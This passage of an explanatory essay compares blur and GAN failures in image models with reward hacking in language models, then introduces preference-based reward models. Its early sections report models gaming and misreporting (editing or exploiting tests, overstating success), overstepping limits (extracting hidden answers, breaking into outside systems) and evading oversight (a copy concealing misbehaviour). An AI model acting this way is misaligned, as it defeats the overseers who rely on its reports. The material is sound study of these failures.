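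Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions. The figures below come from tasks in which two tests contradict each other:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, large software | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
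| Option to stop and ask for a human, large software | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero for the models tested, but it also made them worse at the original tasks, which were possible to solve. Letting models read the tests but not edit them preserved their honest performance and blocked the most direct way to cheat, though they could still write answers tailored to the tests.

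These rates don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. They also depend on both willingness and skill, since a model that tries to cheat and fails counts as not cheating. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research organisation, examined real coding sessions and found high rates of models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work.

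### When cheating spoils the measurement

By June 2026, cheating had become so frequent that METR could not measure one model properly. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tests include more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

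The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

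| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

All three ways of scoring the attempts are flawed. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do and produces an estimate far beyond the task lengths the tests can measure. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

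METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond others of its time. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Among the public models METR had tested with the same software, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate. METR cautions that the wording of the task and surrounding prompts can affect this rate.

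Other results from 2026 are consistent with this. Cursor, a programming software company, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of programming tasks. According to Rogero, the reviewing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

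### What training on flawed tests teaches

A model that cheats during an evaluation is usually not learning from that evaluation's score, so if it tends to exploit tests, it must have acquired the tendency earlier. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) investigates whether the tendency comes from reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason through mathematics and programming problems.

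Researchers built eight settings in which an unintended action scores well, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, the model handles customer service and must send every customer a link to rate the conversation. A model that games the ratings sends the link less often to angry customers. In another, the model sorts a user's emails, one of which recommends a better email assistant. The researchers checked whether the model hid that email more often than a similar one recommending a different kind of assistant.

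All the leading models the researchers tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of publicly available models in which developers had trained the first with reinforcement learning to produce the second. In every pair, the second model gamed the specification more often, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

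Part of this increase may reflect greater ability more than a greater inclination to cheat. The models without the extra training sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to be able to cheat. Giving models more room to reason had a weaker effect, and every model gamed the specification less in at least one setting when it reasoned more.

Reinforcement learning may also strengthen a habit that a model already has. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) used mathematical puzzles for which they could check both whether an answer passed the test and whether it was correct. They first trained models to imitate worked examples. The models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of those examples contained cheating, and later reinforcement learning made the cheating worse and spread it to other kinds of task.

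Specification gaming can develop into more harmful behaviour. Anthropic first studied this in a controlled setting, then in November 2025 published a study of models that learned to exploit flawed tasks in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its products. Rogero reports that learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

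In a later experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 environments they knew allowed cheating. In simulated evaluations, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to obtain an answer key, which the starting model never did. It appeared to behave well when there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving. The researchers consider the experiment a plausible picture of training without serious efforts to prevent cheating. It doesn't show that models trained with such efforts would behave the same way.

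### The blurred picture beside the gaming agent

The blurred picture and the circling boat both meet an objective and miss a goal, but they differ in other respects:

| | Blurred picture | Gaming agent |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the failure | An average of plausible answers | A loophole found by search |
| Effect on the world | None during training; the reference picture is fixed | Its actions can change the situation, and sometimes the test |
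| Effect of greater capability | Brings the output closer to the same average | Can open up new kinds of failure |
| Information about what people want | Only the loss and the examples | For a language model, often written instructions as well |

An engineer can predict the average that pixel error will produce before training anything, as Blau and Michaeli did with their blurred digits. The boat's circling followed from the scoring rule combined with where the targets stood and how soon they reappeared, and the designers learned about it by watching. Image losses can also have loopholes, such as the measure that gives a perfect score to a picture that is equally bad everywhere. The contrast is therefore between pixel error's averaging and the discovery of a loophole, and either kind of failure could in principle occur in either field.

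A colouring network can't lower its loss by altering the original photograph, but GenProg did something similar when it deleted the reference file. Krakovna and colleagues call interference with the objective itself "reward tampering", and suggest that it could extend to people. For example, a traffic system meant to satisfy its users might nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Preventing an agent from altering the test helps, but the special answers in the read-only experiment show that an agent can still exploit a test it can't alter.

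A more capable image network still blurs whatever its input leaves uncertain. Krakovna and colleagues argue that with agents, a poor learning algorithm may end up close to what the designer intended because it can't find the intricate solution that a better one would. Language models' methods of cheating have become more elaborate, which fits this argument. It is less clear that more capable models cheat more often. In Zhong and colleagues' tests they generally did, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, and Rogero cites another set of tests in which more capable models cheated less overall. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* leaves open how further improvements will affect how often models cheat.

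A language model can also produce text about the difference between its task and its test. OpenAI's records of models in training include the line "Let's hack" just before a model exploits a test, and some models mention an instruction not to cheat and then cheat. This suggests that the model has some representation of what the user wanted. A network trained only on pixel error has no comparable way to express one. However, in another study that Rogero cites, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning, but the models often described the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Written reasoning may also leave out whatever produced the behaviour. The evolved programs that played dead show that a system can respond to a test without representing anybody's wishes.

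The two failures also differ in how easily people notice them. Anyone can see that a lawn is blurred, but a program that passes its tests by cheating looks like a success. When Zhong and colleagues asked language models to find the cheating in their records, the models caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on the large pieces of software. METR reports that incidents at OpenAI included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI detected and shared these incidents, and says it would worry more if a future model showed far fewer, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

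### One problem or two?

One argument for treating these as the same problem at different strengths is that both designers left something out of the objective, and training had no other source of information about what was missing. On this view, an incomplete objective produces blur when the system can only return a picture. A system that can steer a boat or edit files can satisfy such an objective in more ways, so the results are stranger and potentially more harmful.

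Some cases fall between the two, which supports this view. In a 2018 study of chest X-rays, networks trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. They performed much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, although these were ordinary image networks that took no actions and were not trained with reinforcement learning. They learned a shortcut rather than an average. But the objective of labelling scans correctly was reasonable, so this could equally be the separate problem of learning a wrong rule from the examples.

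The opposing view is that blur is ordinary model misspecification, which means fitting data with a model whose assumptions are false. Squared error assumes a single cluster of plausible values. Predicting odds for each colour dropped that assumption, which removed the bias towards grey. No agent had to search for a weakness, and we learn little from the repair about how to stop an agent from finding one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that large models bring qualitatively new risks because they can reason about how people evaluate them, so engineers can't treat their hacking as a collection of local bugs.

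The first view seems right about the cause of the boat's behaviour, but the second is more useful for predicting what language models will do. With pixel error, we can work out the result from the objective, because the same average minimises squared error however the task is worded. But changing the instructions cut GPT-5's rate of cheating on one set of contradictory tests from 92% to 1%, while the tests stayed the same, which suggests that the objective isn't the main thing that determines what a language model does.

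In "inoculation prompting", a remedy from Anthropic's 2025 study, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model can still earn reward by exploiting the same flawed tests, but it picks up less of the other bad behaviour. Rogero's explanation is that the model is then following instructions when it cheats, so training doesn't reward it for disobeying them. Researchers understand little about why the method works, and they have found gaps in it. Still, it suggests that what a language model learns from a flawed objective depends partly on what it has been told about the task, whereas a network that learns only to reduce pixel error receives no instructions.

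## What happens when a network learns the loss by telling real from fake?

Most repairs described so far required somebody to work out what was wrong with a loss and write a better formula. Isola and colleagues wanted a network to do this work. The designer would state only a high-level goal, "make the output indistinguishable from reality", and training would produce a loss to match. A blurred picture would score badly because it is easy to tell from a photograph, even if nobody had thought to penalise blur.

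In his lecture slides *Image-to-Image Translation*, Efros (2025), who worked on pix2pix, first shows one loss designed for colouring pictures and another for enlarging them. He then puts up the heading "Universal loss?" and introduces generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to judge another's output. The method is general, but each task ends up with its own loss because the judging network learns from that task's examples.

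### Two networks that train together

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture. The discriminator, D, takes a picture and returns a probability that it is real. Each round of training has two steps:

1. The computer takes a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones. It adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the probabilities for the real pictures and lower them for the generated ones.
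2. It generates a fresh batch and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the probabilities that the discriminator returns for these pictures. The discriminator's own weights stay fixed during this step.

The second step is possible because the discriminator is a formula, so we can use calculus to compute how each pixel affects the probability and how each of the generator's weights affects that pixel. The discriminator replaces pixel error as the loss, but it keeps changing. Once the generator stops making one kind of mistake, the discriminator's adjustments depend on whatever differences remain between real and fake images.

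Both steps use the same quantity:

V(D, G) = average of ln D(x) over real pictures x + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z

The first step raises V and the second lowers it. If the discriminator always gave the correct label a probability of 1, V would be 0. If it returned ½ for every picture, V would be 2 ln ½, or about −1.39.

Goodfellow and colleagues recommended changing the second step so that the generator is trained to raise ln D instead of lowering ln(1 − D). Early in training, the generated pictures are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and ln(1 − D) is then almost flat. When the discriminator gives a picture a 0.001 probability of being real, ln D is about a thousand times as steep, so the generator learns much faster. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the original version, in which both networks share one formula, as interesting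 mainly because it is easy to analyse.

### What the learned loss measures

Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator becomes as good as possible. Let p_data(x) be how common picture x is among real pictures, and p_g(x) how common it is among generated ones. The picture contributes

p_data(x) × ln D(x) + p_g(x) × ln(1 − D(x))

to V. The slope of this expression is zero when p_data(x)/D(x) equals p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), which gives the optimal discriminator:

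D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

A picture three times as common among real pictures as among generated ones gets a probability of 0.75. Putting D* back into the formula for V gives

V(D*, G) = −ln 4 + 2 × JS(p_data, p_g)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, mix the two distributions in equal parts, find how far each one is from the mixture, and average the two results. The distance from the mixture is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for p_data is the average over real pictures of ln(p_data(x) / mixture(x)). The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2 if they have nothing in common. V(D*, G) therefore runs from −1.39, when the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, to 0, when no generated picture could be a real one.

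A loss learned this way measures the distance between real and artificial pictures as groups, as in Blau and Michaeli's definition of realism. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) points out that, under such a definition, asking whether a single picture is realistic makes no sense.

For the earlier pixel that was black (0) in 60% of photographs and white (100) in the rest, squared error favoured a guess of 40. The learned loss reverses that verdict:

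| Generator's output | Average squared error | V with the best discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Always white | 6,000 | −0.84 |
| Always black | 4,000 | −1.06 |
| Black 60% of the time, white 40% | 4,800 | −1.39 |

Lower is better in both columns. No real pixel has the value 40, so D* is zero there and the guess gets the worst possible score. The generator that picks black and white at random in the true proportions gets the best score.

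The table also shows a weakness of the theory. A perfect discriminator would reject a value of 1, which is almost black, as firmly as 40, so its score would not show which way the generator should move. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) notes that a discriminator that is constant on the real data and constant on the generated data causes problems in practice. Real discriminators are imperfect and their scores usually change gradually, so training has a slope to follow.

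Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generated distribution, p_g, converges to the real one, but only under three conditions that actual training doesn't meet. The networks must have enough capacity, the discriminator must reach its optimum at every step, and each update must change p_g directly. In practice, training adjusts the generator's weights instead, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that this lacks theoretical guarantees.

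A discriminator also evaluates pixels together. If two neighbouring pixels always match in real photographs, minimising squared error could still make both mid-grey. A discriminator can learn to reject any pair that doesn't match. Isola and colleagues call this a structured loss, and say it can in theory penalise any structure that differs between the output and the target.

### How pix2pix uses it

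The generator described so far makes pictures from random numbers, but a program that turns maps into aerial photographs must also respect the map. The discriminator in pix2pix therefore sees pairs. A real pair is an input with its true output, and a fake pair is an input with a generated output. If x is the input and y the true output, the quantity becomes

V(D, G) = average of ln D(x, y) + average of ln(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))

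This is a conditional GAN, because the judgement depends on the input. Isola and colleagues found that it produced much sharper pictures than absolute pixel error but also introduced visual artefacts in some tasks. They reduced the artefacts by training the generator to lower

V + 100 × average absolute pixel error

The 100 doesn't make accuracy a hundred times as important as realism, since the two terms are in different units.

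Absolute error gets the layout of a picture roughly right, so the discriminator only has to handle detail. In pix2pix, it classifies patches of 70 × 70 pixels in a 256 × 256 picture as real or fake and averages the results. It has fewer weights and runs faster than a discriminator that takes in the whole picture, and it works on pictures of any size.

In early experiments the generator learned to ignore the random numbers, so Isola and colleagues instead used dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. The output still varied only slightly. A generator that gives one answer per input can't reproduce a 60–40 split between black and white. The best it can do in the table above is always to answer black, which is at least a colour that real pixels have. So pix2pix tends to produce one sharp picture for each input, and a viewer can't tell from it that others were possible.

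### Results on streets, maps and labels

To find out which parts of the loss mattered, Isola and colleagues returned to producing street photographs from labelled regions, using the Cityscapes collection. As before, a separate recognition program tried to label the synthetic photographs. Class overlap is the area where the program's label and the true label agree, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes.

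| Loss | Pixels labelled correctly | Class overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 42% | 0.11 |
| Unconditional GAN | 22% | 0.01 |
| Conditional GAN | 57% | 0.16 |
| Absolute error + unconditional GAN | 64% | 0.15 |
| Absolute error + conditional GAN (pix2pix) | 66% | 0.17 |
| Real photographs | 80% | 0.21 |

The recognition program often errs even on real photographs, so 0.17 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the same network and combined loss reached only 0.14 in a separate run with larger training batches. But the combined loss beats absolute error by a wide margin, and the unconditional GAN fails badly.

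The learned term also restored colour. The overlap between the colours of generated and real street scenes, measured on the green-to-red scale, rose from 0.69 with absolute error alone to 0.84 with the combined loss.

About 50 people judged each method in a real-or-fake test like the earlier one for colouring. When the networks turned maps into aerial photographs, people took 18.9% of the pix2pix pictures for real, compared with 0.8% of those from a network trained on absolute error. When the networks turned photographs into maps, the figures were 6.1% and 2.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Isola and colleagues suggest that small errors are easier to see in a map, with its straight lines and regular shapes, than in a messy aerial view.

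The learned loss helped least where the task had a clear right answer. A network trained with plain absolute error labelled the pixels of street photographs more accurately than the conditional GAN, and its class overlap was also higher, at 0.35 compared with 0.22. The conditional GAN's label maps looked sharp and plausible at a glance but contained many small objects that weren't in the photographs. In the earlier human test of colouring, Zhang and colleagues' specially designed loss did better than pix2pix.

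This is good evidence that one recipe, with the same network design and formula, can give reasonable results on tasks that had previously needed separate methods. Sometimes very little data was enough for decent results. Training on 400 pictures of building fronts, for example, took under two hours on one graphics processor. The recipe was not the best method for every task, and Isola and colleagues did not say it was.

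### Realistic pictures of the wrong thing

A network can also meet the goal of making images "indistinguishable from reality" without producing what its designer wanted. The unconditional GAN in the table scored 0.01 because its generator produced nearly the same picture for every input. Its discriminator did not receive the input, so the loss rewarded any realistic street, whether or not it matched the input.

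The generator had two separate faults. It ignored the input, which was a true King Midas problem because a generator could do this and still reach the lowest possible loss. It also repeated one picture, which was a failure of training, because a perfect discriminator would detect that one street kept coming up, just as it penalises a generator that always answers black. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned of this repetition, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", and researchers now call it mode collapse. Either change to the objective fixed most of the damage. Giving the discriminator the input raised the overlap to 0.16, and adding absolute error, which also depends on the true picture, raised it to 0.15.

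### A hidden message in the map

Both repairs need matched examples, such as a map and a photograph of the same streets. CycleGAN, a later method, does without them. It trains one network, F, to turn photographs into maps and another, B, to turn maps into photographs, with a discriminator for each kind of picture. To stop the networks from ignoring their inputs, its designers added a penalty on the round trip:

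‖B(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(B(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph and y is a map. If a photograph becomes a map and then a photograph again, the result should match the original. The hope is that the map in the middle will have to show what the photograph showed.

This is close to Wiener's back-translation test, which he called necessary but not sufficient. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) showed how a trained network could pass it without doing what the designers hoped. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, but the dots reappeared in exactly the right places when the second network turned the map back into a photograph.

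The map contained the information in variations too faint to see. When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast, regions that had looked solid were full of fine texture that real maps lacked. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any noise could, and saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels did little harm, even though the visible map consists of such smooth areas. So the second network relied mostly on the hidden signal, not the visible map.

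In another test, Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the second network drew both trees. They could also alter almost any map imperceptibly so that the second network turned it into an aerial photograph of their choice.

An ordinary map does not contain enough detail to recover the original photograph, because the same map fits a vast number of photographs, with different roof colours and trees in different places. A faint signal hidden in the map made the photograph recoverable, as the penalty required, while keeping the map realistic enough for the discriminator. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel to store the missing details openly, but they had not yet tested this.

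Unlike blur, this was the sort of loophole that gaming agents find, even though these networks only made pictures. It arose partly because both networks were learning at once. As training went on, the second network responded to ever smaller changes in the map, which made hiding information easier. Chu and colleagues therefore advise caution with any loss that passes one network's output through another, including GAN and perceptual losses.

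### Tumours that appear and disappear

A hidden signal in a street map is harmless, but the same kind of loss could cause harm in medical imaging, a use that Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) studied in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. Magnetic resonance imaging produces several types of brain scan, and some researchers had trained networks to translate one type into another for doctors to read. Cohen and colleagues translated a type called FLAIR into a type called T1.

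The researchers used synthetic scans, half with tumours, to compare CycleGAN, a conditional GAN and plain absolute error. For each method, they trained 11 networks, varying the share of T1 training scans with tumours from 0% to 100%. For CycleGAN, half the FLAIR training scans were always healthy. The other two methods need matched pairs, so the share with tumours changed in both the T1 and FLAIR scans. An image classifier then checked translations of 300 new scans for tumours.

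A faithful translation would contain the same number of tumours whatever the training mix. With CycleGAN, the share of translated scans classified as having tumours rose with the share of tumour scans in the T1 training set. When all the T1 examples were healthy, the network removed tumours from the scans of patients who had them, and when all the examples had tumours, it added tumours to scans of healthy brains. The conditional GAN's classifications varied less, but its pixel errors changed with the training mix, and in the sample pictures the tumours grew as the share rose. The network trained with absolute error as its loss distorted the scans least, and failed badly only when it had to translate tumours after training on none.

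CycleGAN did what its discriminator rewarded. If every real T1 scan is healthy, the discriminator can easily tell a translated scan with a tumour from a real one, so removing the tumour makes the output harder to detect as fake. The objective measured whether the translated scans as a group looked like the real T1 scans, but a doctor needs to know whether a given scan accurately shows the patient's brain.

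Cohen and colleagues call their leading example a caricature. The scans were synthetic, the classifier was right only 80% of the time, and no hospital would train on tumours alone. But a training set rarely has exactly the same mix of diseases as the next group of patients, and a weaker bias would be harder to notice. They recommend that doctors not interpret such translated images directly, but don't object to using them as extra training data for other programs.

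### What people still choose by hand

The abstract of the pix2pix paper suggests that "reasonable results" are possible "without hand-engineering our loss functions". That is only partly true of pix2pix itself, since a person chose to add absolute error, gave it a weight of 100, and decided that the discriminator should see the input. Someone also chose the size of the patches:

| Patch that the discriminator judges | Class overlap | Appearance |
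|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 pixel | 0.10 | More colourful, but no sharper |
| 16 × 16 | 0.17 | Sharp, with repeating tiles |
| 70 × 70 | 0.17 | Sharp, with fewer tiles |
| Whole picture | 0.11 | Much like 70 × 70 |

A discriminator that judged the whole picture scored no better than absolute error alone, perhaps because a larger network is harder to train. The benefit of learning the loss therefore depended on how much of the picture the discriminator judged, which a person chose by trying several options.

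The training examples matter even more than with pixel error because they define what counts as real. Choosing them is therefore part of designing the loss, as the missing tumours show. Designers also choose how often to update each network and which distance between distributions to use. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, comes from the logarithms that Goodfellow and colleagues wrote into V.

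Recent systems have not reduced the number of such choices. In *Exploiting Semantic and Pixel Representations for Ultra-Low Bitrate Image Compression* (2026), the loss adds a discriminator's score to two squared pixel errors, a distance between features, and an estimate of the file size. The designers set a weight for each of the five terms.

Fixing a learned loss can also mean adding a handwritten one. Many modern GANs build a picture in stages, from small to large, and a discriminator judges the picture at each size. Designers usually expect the early stages to lay out the scene and the later ones to refine it. In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) found that each stage could look realistic at its own size while showing a different picture. Measured over all values, the typical difference between an early stage and the final picture was often more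 than 80% of the final picture's magnitude, and it tended to grow during training. The loss did not require the stages to agree, so Hyun and colleagues added a squared-error penalty for disagreement, with a weight of 0.1, and the stages moved closer together.

### Adversarial losses in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial losses, which come from a discriminator, got a reputation for being unstable. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that much of this instability came from the original formula, which only requires the discriminator to separate real pictures from generated ones. If a single boundary is enough to separate them, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its pictures just across that boundary, wherever that is easiest, and whole categories of real picture may never appear in its output.

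Their system, R3GAN, scores each generated picture relative to a real one, using D(G(z)) − D(x) in place of the two separate terms. This keeps part of the boundary close to every real picture. They also penalise steep slopes in the discriminator's output, around both real and generated pictures, so that training doesn't push the generator away once it has matched the data. They tested the changes on pictures of digits that fall into 1,000 equally common types:

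| Loss | Types that the generator produced |
|---|---|
| Original, slopes penalised at real pictures only | Training failed |
| Relative, slopes penalised at real pictures only | Training failed |
| Original, slopes penalised at both | 693 |
| Relative, slopes penalised at both | 1,000 |

Huang and colleagues had proved that the relative loss with either penalty converges if training starts close enough to the solution. Training normally starts far away, so this proof guarantees little in practice, as the second row shows.

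With a more modern network design, R3GAN also beat StyleGAN2, an earlier GAN, at generating pictures of faces. It scored 2.75 against StyleGAN2's 3.78 on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. FID compares real and generated pictures by the statistics of features from an image-recognition network. Huang and colleagues had not tested R3GAN on large, varied photographs or on making pictures from text.

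FID is a proxy too, and GANs can exploit it. Some discriminators contain a recognition network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and FID uses one too. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such discriminators improved FID without improving pictures in human studies. StyleGAN-XL, which has such a discriminator, gets an FID of 1.85 on a standard set of small pictures, compared with 1.96 for R3GAN (lower is better). But its recall, which measures how much of the variety of real pictures a generator covers, is worse, at 0.47 compared with 0.57.

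With that caution, the figures have kept improving. For ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports an FID of 2.18, and Hyun and colleagues report 1.56. Both systems produce a picture in one pass through the network. The best result in Hyun and colleagues' comparison, 1.13, comes from a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step and needs 500 passes.

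Diffusion models have become the dominant way to generate images and video, and they are displacing GANs in image compression. *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (Yang and Mandt, 2026) explains that early generative compression systems used a GAN to fill in detail lost in compression. Newer ones use diffusion models, which are more stable in training and generate better pictures. Discriminators remain useful as one loss term among several. *One-Step Diffusion for Perceptual Image Compression* (2026) describes a diffusion system that still uses a discriminator but applies it to features instead of pixels. The conflict between realism and accuracy also remains. *Loss-Resilient Semantic Communication over Packet-Loss Networks at Extreme-Low Bandwidth* (2026) identifies faithfulness to the original image as the key challenge for compression systems that generate detail.

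Engineers also use adversarial losses to make diffusion models faster. *SeedVR2* (2025) applies the method to restoring damaged video in one step, and *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several systems that use it to generate images or video in one or a few steps. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) started from a diffusion model that normally took 25 steps. They first trained a copy to generate in one step by minimising squared error, but its pictures were very blurry. They then trained the copy against a discriminator that judged real and generated samples, which made the pictures sharp. The discriminator and the generator each had 8 billion weights.

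Without a penalty on its slope, the discriminator soon separated real from generated samples perfectly, and the generator's output degenerated into flat patches of colour. Even with the penalty, quality began to fall with further training, so Lin and colleagues kept the image generator's weights from after 350 updates.

People then compared the one-step results with those of the original 25-step model. The scores below are the percentage of comparisons that favoured the one-step version minus the percentage that favoured the original:

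| | Visual fidelity (detail, colour, realism) | Correct structure of objects and bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Images | +37.2 | −13.1 |
| Video | +10.4 | −38.5 |

The one-step images also matched their text descriptions slightly less well, with a score of −8.1. Rewarding realism through the discriminator is probably not the main cause of these losses, since seven other one-step image generators, made by various methods, all lost structure compared with their own 25-step originals, and six lost more than this one did. Lin and colleagues suspect that a network with only one step has too little capacity to switch sharply between different kinds of picture. They attribute part of the weaker match with the text to a technique the original model used, which exaggerates how closely pictures follow their descriptions and which training on real pictures doesn't reproduce.

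## What happens when the objective is learned from human judgement?

A discriminator, the judging network in a GAN, rewards outputs that resemble real examples, which helps only if the examples are what the designer wants. People have written many rude, rambling and wrong answers to questions, so a chatbot could pass for a human writer and still be useless. Some tasks have no examples at all. For instance, there is no footage of a simulated one-legged robot doing good backflips. Most people would recognise a good backflip, but it is hard to write a formula for one.

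Researchers therefore collect people's judgements, train a network called a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions as the objective.

### From comparisons to a reward

Earlier researchers had tried this on fairly simple behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to Atari video games and simulated robots. Their method repeats four steps:

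1. The agent acts, at random to begin with, and the computer picks out pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and says which is better, or that they are equally good. If the person can't compare them, the computer discards the pair.
3. The computer adjusts the reward model to predict the answers collected so far.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning method adjusts the agent to raise the reward that the model predicts.

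The third step has to turn choices into scores. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two clips, then

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2. If people choose A three times out of four, the best-fitting lead is ln 3, or about 1.1. Chess ratings work in much the same way. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for each moment in it, so the agent gets a reward at every step even though nobody judged individual steps.

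Training the reward model lowers the average of −ln P over the choices people made, where P is the probability the model gives to each choice. This loss is also written by hand, but it only requires the model to predict those choices, so the standard for a good backflip comes from the person watching.

The formula scores every option on a single scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. If half of a chatbot's users like short answers and half like long ones, both lengths get the same score, which doesn't show that users are split into two groups. The formula also predicts that people will almost never choose a terrible clip over a superb one, but people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which caps the predicted probability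 at 95%.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" asked people to compare clips because they answered more consistently that way than when they scored clips one at a time. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. Results on the seven Atari games were mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat a similar agent trained on the game's own score. An agent that starts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any score, but the people judging the clips gave credit for getting close. In effect they were shaping the reward, as Ng and colleagues' bonuses do, but without the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

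The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. For comparison, researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reproduces:

reward = backward roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward slide)

The robot trained on this formula did flip, but much less elegantly than the one trained on people's choices.

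### Staying close to the starting model

Developers use the same method on language models, with pairs of written answers in place of clips. They start from a model that already writes fluently, and the reward model learns from answers that this model produced. Its scores are therefore less trustworthy for text of a very different kind. A common safeguard is to raise

average predicted reward − λ × KL

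where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tuned model from the starting one, here the average of ln(tuned probability / starting probability) over the tuned model's answers. If tuning made every answer in that average ten times as likely as before, KL would be ln 10, or 2.3.

The model that does best on this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(predicted reward / λ)

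Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. The tuned model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if λ is 1, 88% of the time if λ is 0.5, and practically always if λ is 0.1. If the starting model would never give an answer, the tuned model won't either, whatever the answer's score.

### The score that rises and then falls

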